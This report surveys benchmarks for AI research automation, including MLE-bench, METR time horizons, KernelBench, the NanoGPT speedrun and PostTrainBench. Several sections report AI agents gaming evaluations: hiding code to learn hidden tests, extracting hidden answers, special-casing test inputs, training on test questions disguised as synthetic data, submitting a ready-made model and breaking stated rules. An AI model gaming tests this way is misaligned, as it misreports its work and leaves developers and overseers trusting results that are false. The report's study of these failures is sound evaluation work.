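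Leaked answers may have raised Disarray's score. In four of the 75 competitions, files that the agent is allowed to read reveal the test answers. In one, agents predict which requests for free pizza on an internet forum will succeed, and a data field naming the giver reveals the outcome. OpenAI marks an entry only if its makers report that the agent uses leaked answers, so an agent that trains on every available column might use the pizza field without anybody noticing. But four competitions can add at most 5.3 percentage points to a score, and Disarray led the best unmarked agents by 16, so these leaks can't account for most of its lead.

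OpenAI knew about these faults but wrote that it was "postponing fixes to avoid invalidating the leaderboard", and planned to correct them together in a second version. Keeping the rules fixed is fair to competitors, but it also meant that a test designed to measure risk kept producing wrong results. OpenAI's 2026 decision on the self-improvement threshold drew on a corrected test, MLE-Bench Revised.

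Agent builders have made large claims based on their rankings. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports the top result in 33 of the 75 competitions and suggests that the agent can outdo most human machine-learning researchers in specific, complex tasks. The medals don't support this claim, because the people who entered a Kaggle competition are not a sample of researchers, and many of them competed years ago with older tools. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2026) tested three agents known from the leaderboard, AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent, on medical-imaging challenges. Most of their submissions ranked in the 0th percentile against human experts. The agents lacked knowledge of the field, but they also made engineering mistakes that they shouldn't have made if Kaggle medals measured general engineering skill.

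### Training models on research tasks

Training, unlike a better scaffold, changes the model itself, and what the model learns may carry over to other work. MLE-Dojo, a collection of more than 200 Kaggle challenges, is openly intended for training agents as well as testing them. It includes most of MLE-bench. *AceGRPO* (2026) used the collection for training after removing the 68 competitions that also appear in MLE-bench, leaving 134.

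Some researchers have trained models on MLE-bench tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) describes training a three-billion-parameter model on twelve of the benchmark's competitions. On eight of them, it outscored much larger models without this training. On essay grading, for instance, its score rose from 0.331 to 0.746, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher, at 0.794. The trained model's results are the best of 128 samples on tasks it had trained on, so they show how much training can raise a score but don't show that the model could handle a new problem.

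Until recently, the computing time required limited this kind of training. In reinforcement learning a model makes thousands of attempts, and each attempt at a Kaggle task involves training another model. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of nearly 200 seconds per run. The team, at Meta, had AI agents create small imitations of real tasks, each with only 50 to 200 data points. For example, an animal-recognition problem became one about road damage. Runs on these tasks took under 15 seconds. The trained models won between 20% and 67% more medals on MLE-bench Lite than models trained only to imitate examples.

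Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), from the University of Illinois and Amazon, went further and removed most of the runs. In the usual method, an agent makes n attempts at a task, and each attempt i receives a score rᵢ between 0 and 1. The training program then calculates the attempt's advantage:

advantage of attempt i = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n

The training algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely in future and the rest less likely. Yang's team replaced the real score with a prediction from a copy of the same language model, which reads the agent's code and guesses in seconds how well the code would do.

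The predicted score equals the true score plus a systematic error plus random noise. A systematic error that is the same for every attempt cancels out when the program subtracts the average. But a predictor that overrates one style of solution is harmful, because the agent would learn that style whether or not it worked. Yang and colleagues therefore actually ran about a tenth of the groups of attempts. They used the real scores to fit a correction to the predictions, and gave the real scores more weight when the predictions were unreliable.

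The scores below are a nine-billion-parameter model's average percentiles on the human leaderboards. Neither test includes a task from the training set.

| Training | Computing time (GPU-hours) | Held-out MLE-Dojo tasks | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real runs only | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Predictions with correction | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

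The corrected method cost less than a third as much as training with real runs and worked slightly better. The gain also held on DSBench, a separate set of data-science tasks, where the trained model narrowly beat an untrained one with 120 billion parameters. This is evidence that the skill extends beyond the practised competitions, though not very far, since DSBench's modelling tasks also come from Kaggle. The agent's average percentile of 21.6 is also modest, since it means the agent did better than only about a fifth of the human entries. On image tasks its average percentile was only 7.4.

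Du and colleagues at East China Normal University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reported a much stronger result in October 2026. They present machine-learning engineering as a route towards recursive self-improvement. Their agents turned old Kaggle competitions into training tasks, and they excluded any that overlapped with MLE-bench. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B first on examples of good work and then by reinforcement learning. The reward was about −1 for code that crashed, around 1 for a result worth a bronze or silver medal, and around 2 for gold.

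Training raised the model's medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 37.9% to 72.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 77.3% in the same scaffold, a lead of one competition out of 22. In Claude Code, a general-purpose scaffold, the trained model's rate rose from 42.4% to 69.7%, so it had not merely learned the quirks of the scaffold it trained in.

Du and colleagues also report gains on NatureBench Lite, a set of ten scientific tasks, and on improving scaffolds and algorithms. The scaffold and algorithm tasks are the most relevant to AI research because they involve improving the tools of AI development instead of fitting a model to a dataset. The NatureBench Lite gain is a weaker sign of general skill because the training included other scientific tasks from Nature-family journals.

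### How publication could help developers

One argument that publishing these tests speeds up automated research is that models can be trained on the tasks, as they were in work from 2025 and 2026. But Kaggle's competitions were public long before MLE-bench. OpenAI chose 75 of them and wrote the programs that prepare the data, which in 2024 saved other developers weeks of work. By 2026 agents could convert competitions into tasks themselves, as in Du's project, or invent new tasks, as in Meta's. Withholding the tasks would therefore achieve very little now for Kaggle-style problems.

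Ready-made scoring code may matter more, because it supplies the automatic score that a search or training run needs. Anyone who installs MLE-bench can grade a submission with one command. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) argue that AI research agents have advanced more slowly than coding agents because testing an idea can take days. Their remedy is a model that predicts which of several proposed experiments is worth running. With it, an agent's average score on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, rose from 0.684 to 0.729, where 1 matches the best published result.

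Nobody can generate PaperBench's grading trees from old competitions, because the trees contain weeks of expert judgement about what a correct replication requires. Using them as a training reward would have been expensive at 2025 prices. *AceGRPO* made 25,600 attempts in its training run (400 steps, with eight attempts at each of eight tasks). One attempt at PaperBench cost about $400 to run with o1 and $66 to grade, so the same number would have cost roughly $12 million. That cost is only a temporary barrier, because a large developer pays less than list price for its own models, and Starace and colleagues were already testing a judge that cost a tenth as much.

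Human baselines give developers a goal as well as a comparison. The MLExpert project trains toward such a goal directly, since the agent's reward depends on whether its result would have earned a medal against people. Kaggle had already published those rankings, so MLE-bench added little beyond a convenient format. PaperBench's human baseline of 41.4% was new, but it covers only three papers, so it is of little use for training. Its main effect is to let companies announce that their agents have beaten it.

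Attention is the hardest route to assess, because the entries don't show why each team took part. The 20 entries in under a year suggest that the leaderboard attracted competitors. Some of those teams would have built research agents anyway and only needed somewhere to report a score, but others may have chosen the problem because OpenAI had made it prestigious and easy to measure.

### The case for publishing

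Large developers can build such tests themselves, so they gain little from public ones. OpenAI kept back a set of PaperBench tasks for internal use, and Foster's team, most of them at Meta, developed their method on 40 unreleased AIRS-Bench tasks. Publication mainly helps universities and smaller companies. That help hardly affects the risk that a leading company's models will rapidly improve their successors, but it matters more for the risk that the ability to automate AI research will spread to groups with weaker safeguards. MLExpert shows how close a small open model can come to the leading models on this kind of task.

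Public tests also let outsiders check what companies say. Weco AI, which made AIDE, had claimed that the agent beat more than half of human competitors on Kaggle data-science problems. Chan and colleagues found that the best models available when Weco announced AIDE would beat the median competitor in only about 10% of MLE-bench's competitions, probably because OpenAI had chosen harder problems. Without a second set of tasks, nobody could have seen how much Weco's result depended on its choice of problems. But the leaderboard is not fully transparent, because 12 of the 20 later entries don't release their source code. Outsiders also can't use it to assess models that a company uses internally and hasn't released.

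A common compromise is to publish some tasks and keep a held-out set secret. This protects the measurement, because a model that has only memorised the public tasks will do worse on the secret ones. But anyone can still train on the public tasks and gain real skill from them. Keeping tasks secret also weakens the argument from transparency, since outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. An independent evaluator could hold the secret tasks instead, if developers gave it access to their models before release.

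### How large the effect might be

None of this work measures how much the public release of MLE-bench or PaperBench speeds up a laboratory's AI development. The published gains are on tasks, and they are large on Kaggle problems and still visible on DSBench, but ReX-MLE found almost no carry-over to medical imaging. The ReX-MLE result concerns scaffolds, and trained models might do better.

Judging roughly from the leaderboard, specialised work on MLE-bench produced high scores some months before general models could reach them without it. On MLE-bench Lite, the best unmarked agents reached 80.3% in early 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro Preview and elaborate search. Later in the year, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.3%, within one competition of that result, in a scaffold that lets the model choose its experiments. The stronger general model had made most of the specialised work unnecessary. This comparison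 would understate the benchmark's influence if OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on similar tasks, which is quite possible.

Publishing a benchmark could therefore plausibly speed up the leading companies, but probably only slightly, at least for Kaggle-style engineering, where tasks are plentiful and the skills are a narrow part of AI research. A public collection of detailed grading trees for recent AI papers would help them more, and it would also be one of the better tests of whether a model can do research.

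## METR's time horizon as a warning, a forecast and a roadmap

Kaggle medal rates and replication scores are hard to translate into everyday terms. In March 2025 METR proposed a measure that sounds much simpler, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR chose length because AI agents seemed to have most of the skills they needed for single steps but struggled to string many steps together.

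### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come from RE-Bench, a larger collection called HCAST, and a set of short software tasks, some of which take a person only seconds. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4). METR estimates the length of tasks for which it has no reliable times.

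An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's successes and failures, using the logarithm of task length, so that every doubling counts the same. The curve can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

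Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, quoting METR's data file, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two points make b about 0.59, so the curve predicts that the model will succeed about 66% of the time on a four-hour task and 40% of the time on a 24-hour task. Success falls so gradually with task length that the 80% horizon is only about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

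The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes the results, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The agent's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

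### The series and its doubling times

The early values below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and most of the later ones come from Metavert's copy of METR's data.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
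| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. In January 2026, METR recalculated the trend with a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and got 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024 (METR, 2026). Anthropic uses a doubling time of about four months.

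These figures lead to very different forecasts. The last column below extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 7 months | 3-fold | spring 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | mid-2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 |

The estimates differ mainly because they start in different years. Horizons have grown faster recently, so leaving out older models shortens the estimated doubling time. But a short period contains few models, and the newest models' horizons are the least certain. Lee concluded in April 2026 that the latest acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact. The choice of tasks and the fitting method also affect the estimates. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which cut Claude Opus 4.6's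 horizon from 14.5 to 12 hours.

Even a real acceleration might not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast written in response to the January figures, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, and can't keep increasing it as fast once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing budget.

Equal multiples of the horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent growth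 look more impressive, because the leading models had covered most of this easier range earlier, between GPT-4 and o1. They took 21 months to go from 4 minutes to 40, and then only 14 months to go from 40 minutes to 12 hours.

### How METR, forecasters and companies use the number

METR developed the measure because it was concerned about AI autonomy, and it still tends to prioritize models whose results will help assess the risks of autonomous AI. The measure relates fairly directly to automated research, since a model that can only do tasks of a few minutes needs a person to plan the project and check each piece, while one that can do a month's work could run a whole experiment before anyone looked at it. In its pilot study on forecasting, METR extended the trend and suggested that in under a decade, agents might match human researchers on challenging projects that take months.

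Other forecasters have relied more heavily on the time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, as calling the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". *METR Time Horizons* uses the measure to support a median forecast of three years to artificial general intelligence.

Forecasts have missed in both directions. Greenblatt had seen a reasonable case for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached only two or three hours. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she already thought her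 forecast much too conservative.

AI companies use the same trend to describe their progress. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic projects that AI systems could do tasks that take a person days in 2026 and weeks in 2027. This projection doesn't depend on the faster doubling times, since even at one doubling every seven months, a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 would reach about 106 hours, or more than two and a half working weeks, by December 2027. Anthropic's description of these as tasks that models can "reliably" complete is less well supported, because the 12-hour figure is a 50% horizon, which means the model fails half the time on tasks of that length.

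OpenAI also sorts its agents' results by how long each task would take a person. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the agents completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks, up from 13% in March.

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* says that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time horizons, while investors have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of keeping the curve rising. Time horizon differs from MLE-bench as a target because developers can't train on the whole test. METR keeps some of its tasks private and requires companies that host open models for its tests not to retain the data. But developers can train on other long tasks with automatic scoring, and the fame of METR's chart gives them a commercial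 reason to do so.

### Measurement above 16 hours

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured how long humans took on only five of those and used estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged collection as nearly saturated.

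METR's time horizon estimates are very uncertain for the best models. Claude Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. David Rein of METR wrote of these results, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating made the time horizon even harder to measure in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Depending on how METR scored the cheating, the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The model cheated by reward hacking, which meant exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one case it hid code in its trial submissions to find out about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR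 detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

No way of scoring these runs is clearly right. If a cheating run counts as a success, the model gets credit for work it didn't do. If it counts as a failure, METR may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Excluding the runs avoids both problems, but it biases the result if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve.

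The three values are far apart partly because the curve is so flat. If GPT-5.6 Sol's curve had the same slope as Claude Opus 4.6's, horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours would correspond to success rates of about 45%, 71% and 84% on 16-hour tasks. There are few tasks of that length, so reclassifying a small number of runs can change the estimate from a day and a half of work to more than a month.

The cheating may be a more useful warning than any of the three numbers. Whatever its time horizon, a model that looks for the hidden answers when asked to do research could produce results that its developer wrongly trusts. METR cautions that the prompts in the scaffold can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

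### What the clock and the tasks leave out

As in RE-Bench, the people METR times are new to the code, and METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has even a 50% chance of completing work that would take a company's own researchers 12 hours.

The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, like those in RE-Bench and MLE-bench. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons in areas such as self-driving and computer use grew at similar rates but from very different levels. The growth rate may therefore generalize across domains better than the horizon length itself.

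In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap between METR's tasks and real work. From data that OpenAI and Google published in 2026, he calculated 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Extending METR's trend with a general index of AI ability would give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Much of this gap could exist because newcomers to a task are slow, since Naam cites an estimate that specialists may be up to ten times as fast. The METR values in his comparison are also extrapolated, and staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve. Still, a company planning its research can't treat the hours on METR's chart as hours of its own staff's time.

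In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the 50% bar is arbitrary and too low to show that a system is dependable. He points out that METR's tasks would still be hard enough for current models if the bar were 80% or 95%. Measured progress does depend on the bar. Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon rose only from 66 to 70 minutes, though both changes are within the margin of error.

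METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar over the long run. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and those tasks would have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect model would appear to score below 99%. The right success threshold also depends on how the model is used. As with best-of-k scoring, a 50% success rate is much more useful where a computer can check the result.

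METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that needed judgment than on coding. In one judgment task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's own researchers scored them and considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

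## Speed and training tasks: kernels, NanoGPT and PostTrainBench

In some tests of AI research ability, the AI's whole task is to improve one number, such as a program's running time, the time it takes to train a small language model, or a model's test score after further training. Engineers at AI companies work to improve the same numbers, so these tests are closer to everyday model development than Kaggle competitions are.

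### Writing faster kernels

Kernels, the small chip programs from one of RE-Bench's tasks, do calculations such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Training and running a model consist largely of such calculations, so a faster kernel saves chip time immediately. Good kernels are hard to write. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *KernelBench* that five years passed between the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the release of FlashAttention, a fast kernel for it.

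KernelBench has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete model designs. The model receives working PyTorch code and must write a faster version that gives the same output. The scoring program compares the outputs on five random inputs and times both versions. The main score is the share of tasks on which the new code is correct and more than p times as fast as the original:

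fast_p = (tasks with correct code and a speed-up above p) / (all tasks)

Models are compared with PyTorch rather than with human contestants, and PyTorch already uses expert-tuned kernels for many basic operations. In February 2025, the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks when given one attempt per task. When Ouyang and colleagues gave a model its errors and timings and let it try again, its success rate on single operations rose from 12% to 43%.

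*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the leading models' apparent speed advantage over PyTorch came from the way KernelBench measures speed and correctness. Under the standard rules, GPT-5.5's kernels ran 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. Under stricter rules they ran only 0.88 times as fast, and none of the seven models tested reached 1.

Most of the drop came from a fairer baseline. Recent Nvidia chips have special units that multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision, and PyTorch users can turn them on with one line of code. KernelBench had left them off, so a kernel that used them looked impressive without being better than what engineers already had. The rest of the drop came from also testing each kernel on larger, smaller and negative numbers. KernelBench's original inputs were all positive, and GPT-5.5 had exploited this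 on an operation that changes only negative numbers. Its kernel detected the test and returned the input unchanged, for a recorded speed-up of 374 times.

The corrected average understates how useful the kernels are. GPT-5.5's kernels still beat PyTorch on 52% of single operations and 65% of sequences, and a company could keep those kernels and use PyTorch for everything else. The models also received no feedback, although feedback had helped a great deal in 2025. However, 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory than PyTorch, which makes them unusable if the chip runs out of memory.

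### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

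Speed-ups multiply, so three separate changes that each made the code 3.7 times faster would together almost produce a 52-fold gain. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it "should not be read as a real-world training speedup". A company's production code leaves far less room for improvement, since its engineers have been tuning it for years. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026 by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes Anthropic's automated research test as running on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. If that test is the same task, the hardware differs too, and many of the changes Claude found would not apply to a large training run.

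Anthropic considers it more informative to compare the multiple across models, and with a person's, than to look at the multiple alone. Every model gets the same code and checks, so the rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that Claude has become much better at this work. Anthropic also calls Claude's performance superhuman, but the evidence for that is weaker, because the human figure covers at most one working day and doesn't show how far a person could get in a month.

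### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun shows what people can do with more time. It is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The model has 124 million parameters, the same as the smallest GPT-2, and training stops when its loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A loss of 3.28 is equivalent to the uncertainty in choosing among about 27 equally likely options (e^3.28 ≈ 27).

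Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR (2026) classified every record with the help of Claude Code. It found that ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, ideas adapted from earlier work by a further factor of 3, and new inventions by a further factor of 1.6. One invention was Muon, an optimiser (the rule by which a model's weights are adjusted during training), which developers later used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

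AI agents shared credit with people for four of the records. One of the agents was Locus, which Intology had claimed beat experts on RE-Bench. Another, Station, found that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months. METR judged none of the four ideas deep, though it noted that they looked much like other recent records. It didn't know how much people had directed the agents or how many attempts had failed.

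*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) turns the record history of the NanoGPT speedrun into 19 tasks. In each task, the agent receives the code for one record and must reproduce the improvement that led to the next, with or without hints. The agents tested in 2025 struggled even when the hints described the improvement in detail, and the best recovered only 46% of the human speed-up.

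A newer track of the contest counts training steps instead of minutes. Contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings, so faster kernels don't help. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* reported that agents using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had both beaten the human record of 2,990 steps, with the Opus agent reaching 2,930. The agents needed about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, and staff intervened about 100 times. The Opus agent kept stopping to ask for instructions it didn't need. The GPT-5.5 agent never stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

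The agents had read other contestants' public submissions and built heavily on them. In a separate run, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

For its August test, Prime Intellect cut off internet access and ran 18 models, some for more than a week. Because results vary with the random numbers used in training, an agent had to train with its method eight times and reach the target on average, with a small margin to spare. This rule stopped models from passing on a lucky run, which some had tried to do earlier. The table gives some results in training steps, where fewer is better.

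| Model | Best after 24 hours | Best overall | Share of human gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting code | – | 3,290 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Human record | – | 2,600 | 100% |

Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, so Fable 5's early lead over Opus 5 could be due to chance. Fable 5's final lead is much larger, but it ran for almost nine days, compared with three for Opus 5. None of the models found a fundamentally new method. Some may also have known the winning ideas from their training data, even though they had no internet access.

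The logs may be better evidence of research ability than the step counts. The models mostly had the same ideas, but the weaker ones abandoned an idea after one bad run or a crash caused by their own mistake. The stronger ones repeated borderline experiments, retried failed ideas after the rest of the method had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent took its own measurement of the random variation instead of relying on the figure in its instructions, which Prime Intellect had set slightly too high.

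Agents do worse on other versions of the test. Intology's own NanoGPT-Bench allows them about 2.7 days, and Prime Intellect reports that agents recovered less than 10% of the progress humans made in five months.

### PostTrainBench

A developer first trains a base model to predict text and then post-trains it to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can do the post-training alone. The agent receives a base model, a target test, one H100 chip and ten hours. It has internet access but no starter code or training data, so it must find or create the data, choose a method and run the training. The benchmark has 28 combinations of model and test, drawn from four base models of up to four billion parameters and seven tests covering mathematics, programming, science, health advice, creative writing and the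 use of software tools.

The overall score is a weighted average of the seven tests. Each test's weight depends on how much the official post-trained versions of the models improve on the base models:

weight of a test ∝ 1 / (official score − base score)

The base models average 7.5% and the official versions 51.1%, a gap of 43.6 points. The weights divide this gap equally among the tests, so an agent gains about 6.2 points for matching the official versions on any one of them. It can gain more by beating them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on the tool-use test, against 85% for the official versions, and that test alone provided about a quarter of its total gain.

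The official models are an odd human baseline. Expert teams used thousands of hours of chip time to make assistants that could do many things, while the agent trains a separate model for each test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised a Google model to 89% on the tool-use test, compared with 67% for Google's own version. This shows that the agent can reach a narrow target, but not that it can produce a better assistant. A fairer comparison would be with what one engineer could do in ten hours with the same chip, but nobody has measured that yet.

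The latest scores come from *TrainExplorer*, published in November 2026. The earlier ones come from Rank and colleagues, except for AutoTrainess, an agent system from June.

| Agent system | Language model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base models) | – | 7.5% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| None (base models shown worked examples) | – | 18.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
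| AutoTrainess | GPT-5.4 | 26.9% |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.2 | 31.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| TrainExplorer | GLM-5.2 | 39.0% |
| None (official models) | – | 51.1% |

The early progress was easier than it looks, because base models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format. A few worked examples in the prompt raise their score to 18.1% without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions, and thought approaching 50% would require harder methods such as reinforcement learning. The best agents have now gone beyond the easy gains, but they remain far behind on difficult material such as competition mathematics, where TrainExplorer's models average 11%, against 29% for the official versions.

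Agents also cheated. Rank and colleagues forbade training on test questions and submitting a different model, and used a language model to check each run. Among the agents they added later, this checker flagged 23 cases of training on test material. Some agents loaded the test directly, while others copied questions into data they labelled as synthetic. One submitted a ready-made official model after its own training failed. Another acknowledged a rule against using a paid service to generate data but broke it hours later, probably because the rule had dropped out of its working memory.

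A flagged run receives the base model's score, so detected cheating doesn't raise the average, but the checker can miss cases. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues see this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Their results only weakly support this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

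### Agents built to score well

Several groups have built agent systems around PostTrainBench. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, observed that general coding agents made mistakes an experienced engineer would avoid, such as formatting training examples wrongly. They gave the agent a set of tools and rules for preparing data, training, evaluating and planning. The agent must check how the test presents its questions before it builds a dataset, try a small run before a full one, and record each experiment and its result. Yu and colleagues put human experience into this scaffold and did not retrain the language model that controls the agent.

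These tools raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2% to 26.9% and the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.1% to 19.6%. Rank and colleagues report 20.2% for GPT-5.4 without the tools, and TrainExplorer's table lists 19.0%, so GPT-5.4's gain is about as large as the disagreement over its baseline. DeepSeek's gain is more convincing, and it suggests that written expertise is most useful to models with less expertise of their own.

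TrainExplorer addresses a different weakness, which is that agents usually stick to the first training method they choose. Its planning agent selects methods to try from a library of more than 300 research papers. Each experiment then changes only the data or only the training, so the agent can tell what caused an improvement. When both used GLM-5.2, TrainExplorer beat Claude Code by 7.3 points. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is only 2.8 points, which could be due to chance, given how much repeated runs vary.

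Model developers have also begun to publish PostTrainBench scores. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a self-reported score of 37.1% for MiniMax M3.

### Why developers would optimise for these scores anyway

The automatic scores in these tests are cheap to produce. A run at the speedrun's record pace uses eight chips for 1.43 minutes and costs less than 60 cents at the rental prices Rank and colleagues give. A PostTrainBench attempt costs up to $30 in chip time. At that price, a training run with as many attempts as AceGRPO's would cost about $770,000, which a large developer could easily afford. The same number of attempts on PaperBench would cost roughly $12 million.

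The results are also useful in themselves, unlike a medal in an old Kaggle competition, because a faster kernel or a more efficient optimiser reduces an AI company's largest expense. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by the newsletter thezvi, describes a test in which the model writes faster kernels for an OpenAI chip, which is work the company has good reason to want done. OpenAI used that test, NanoGPT and a shortened PostTrainBench as part of the evidence in deciding that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's self-improvement threshold.

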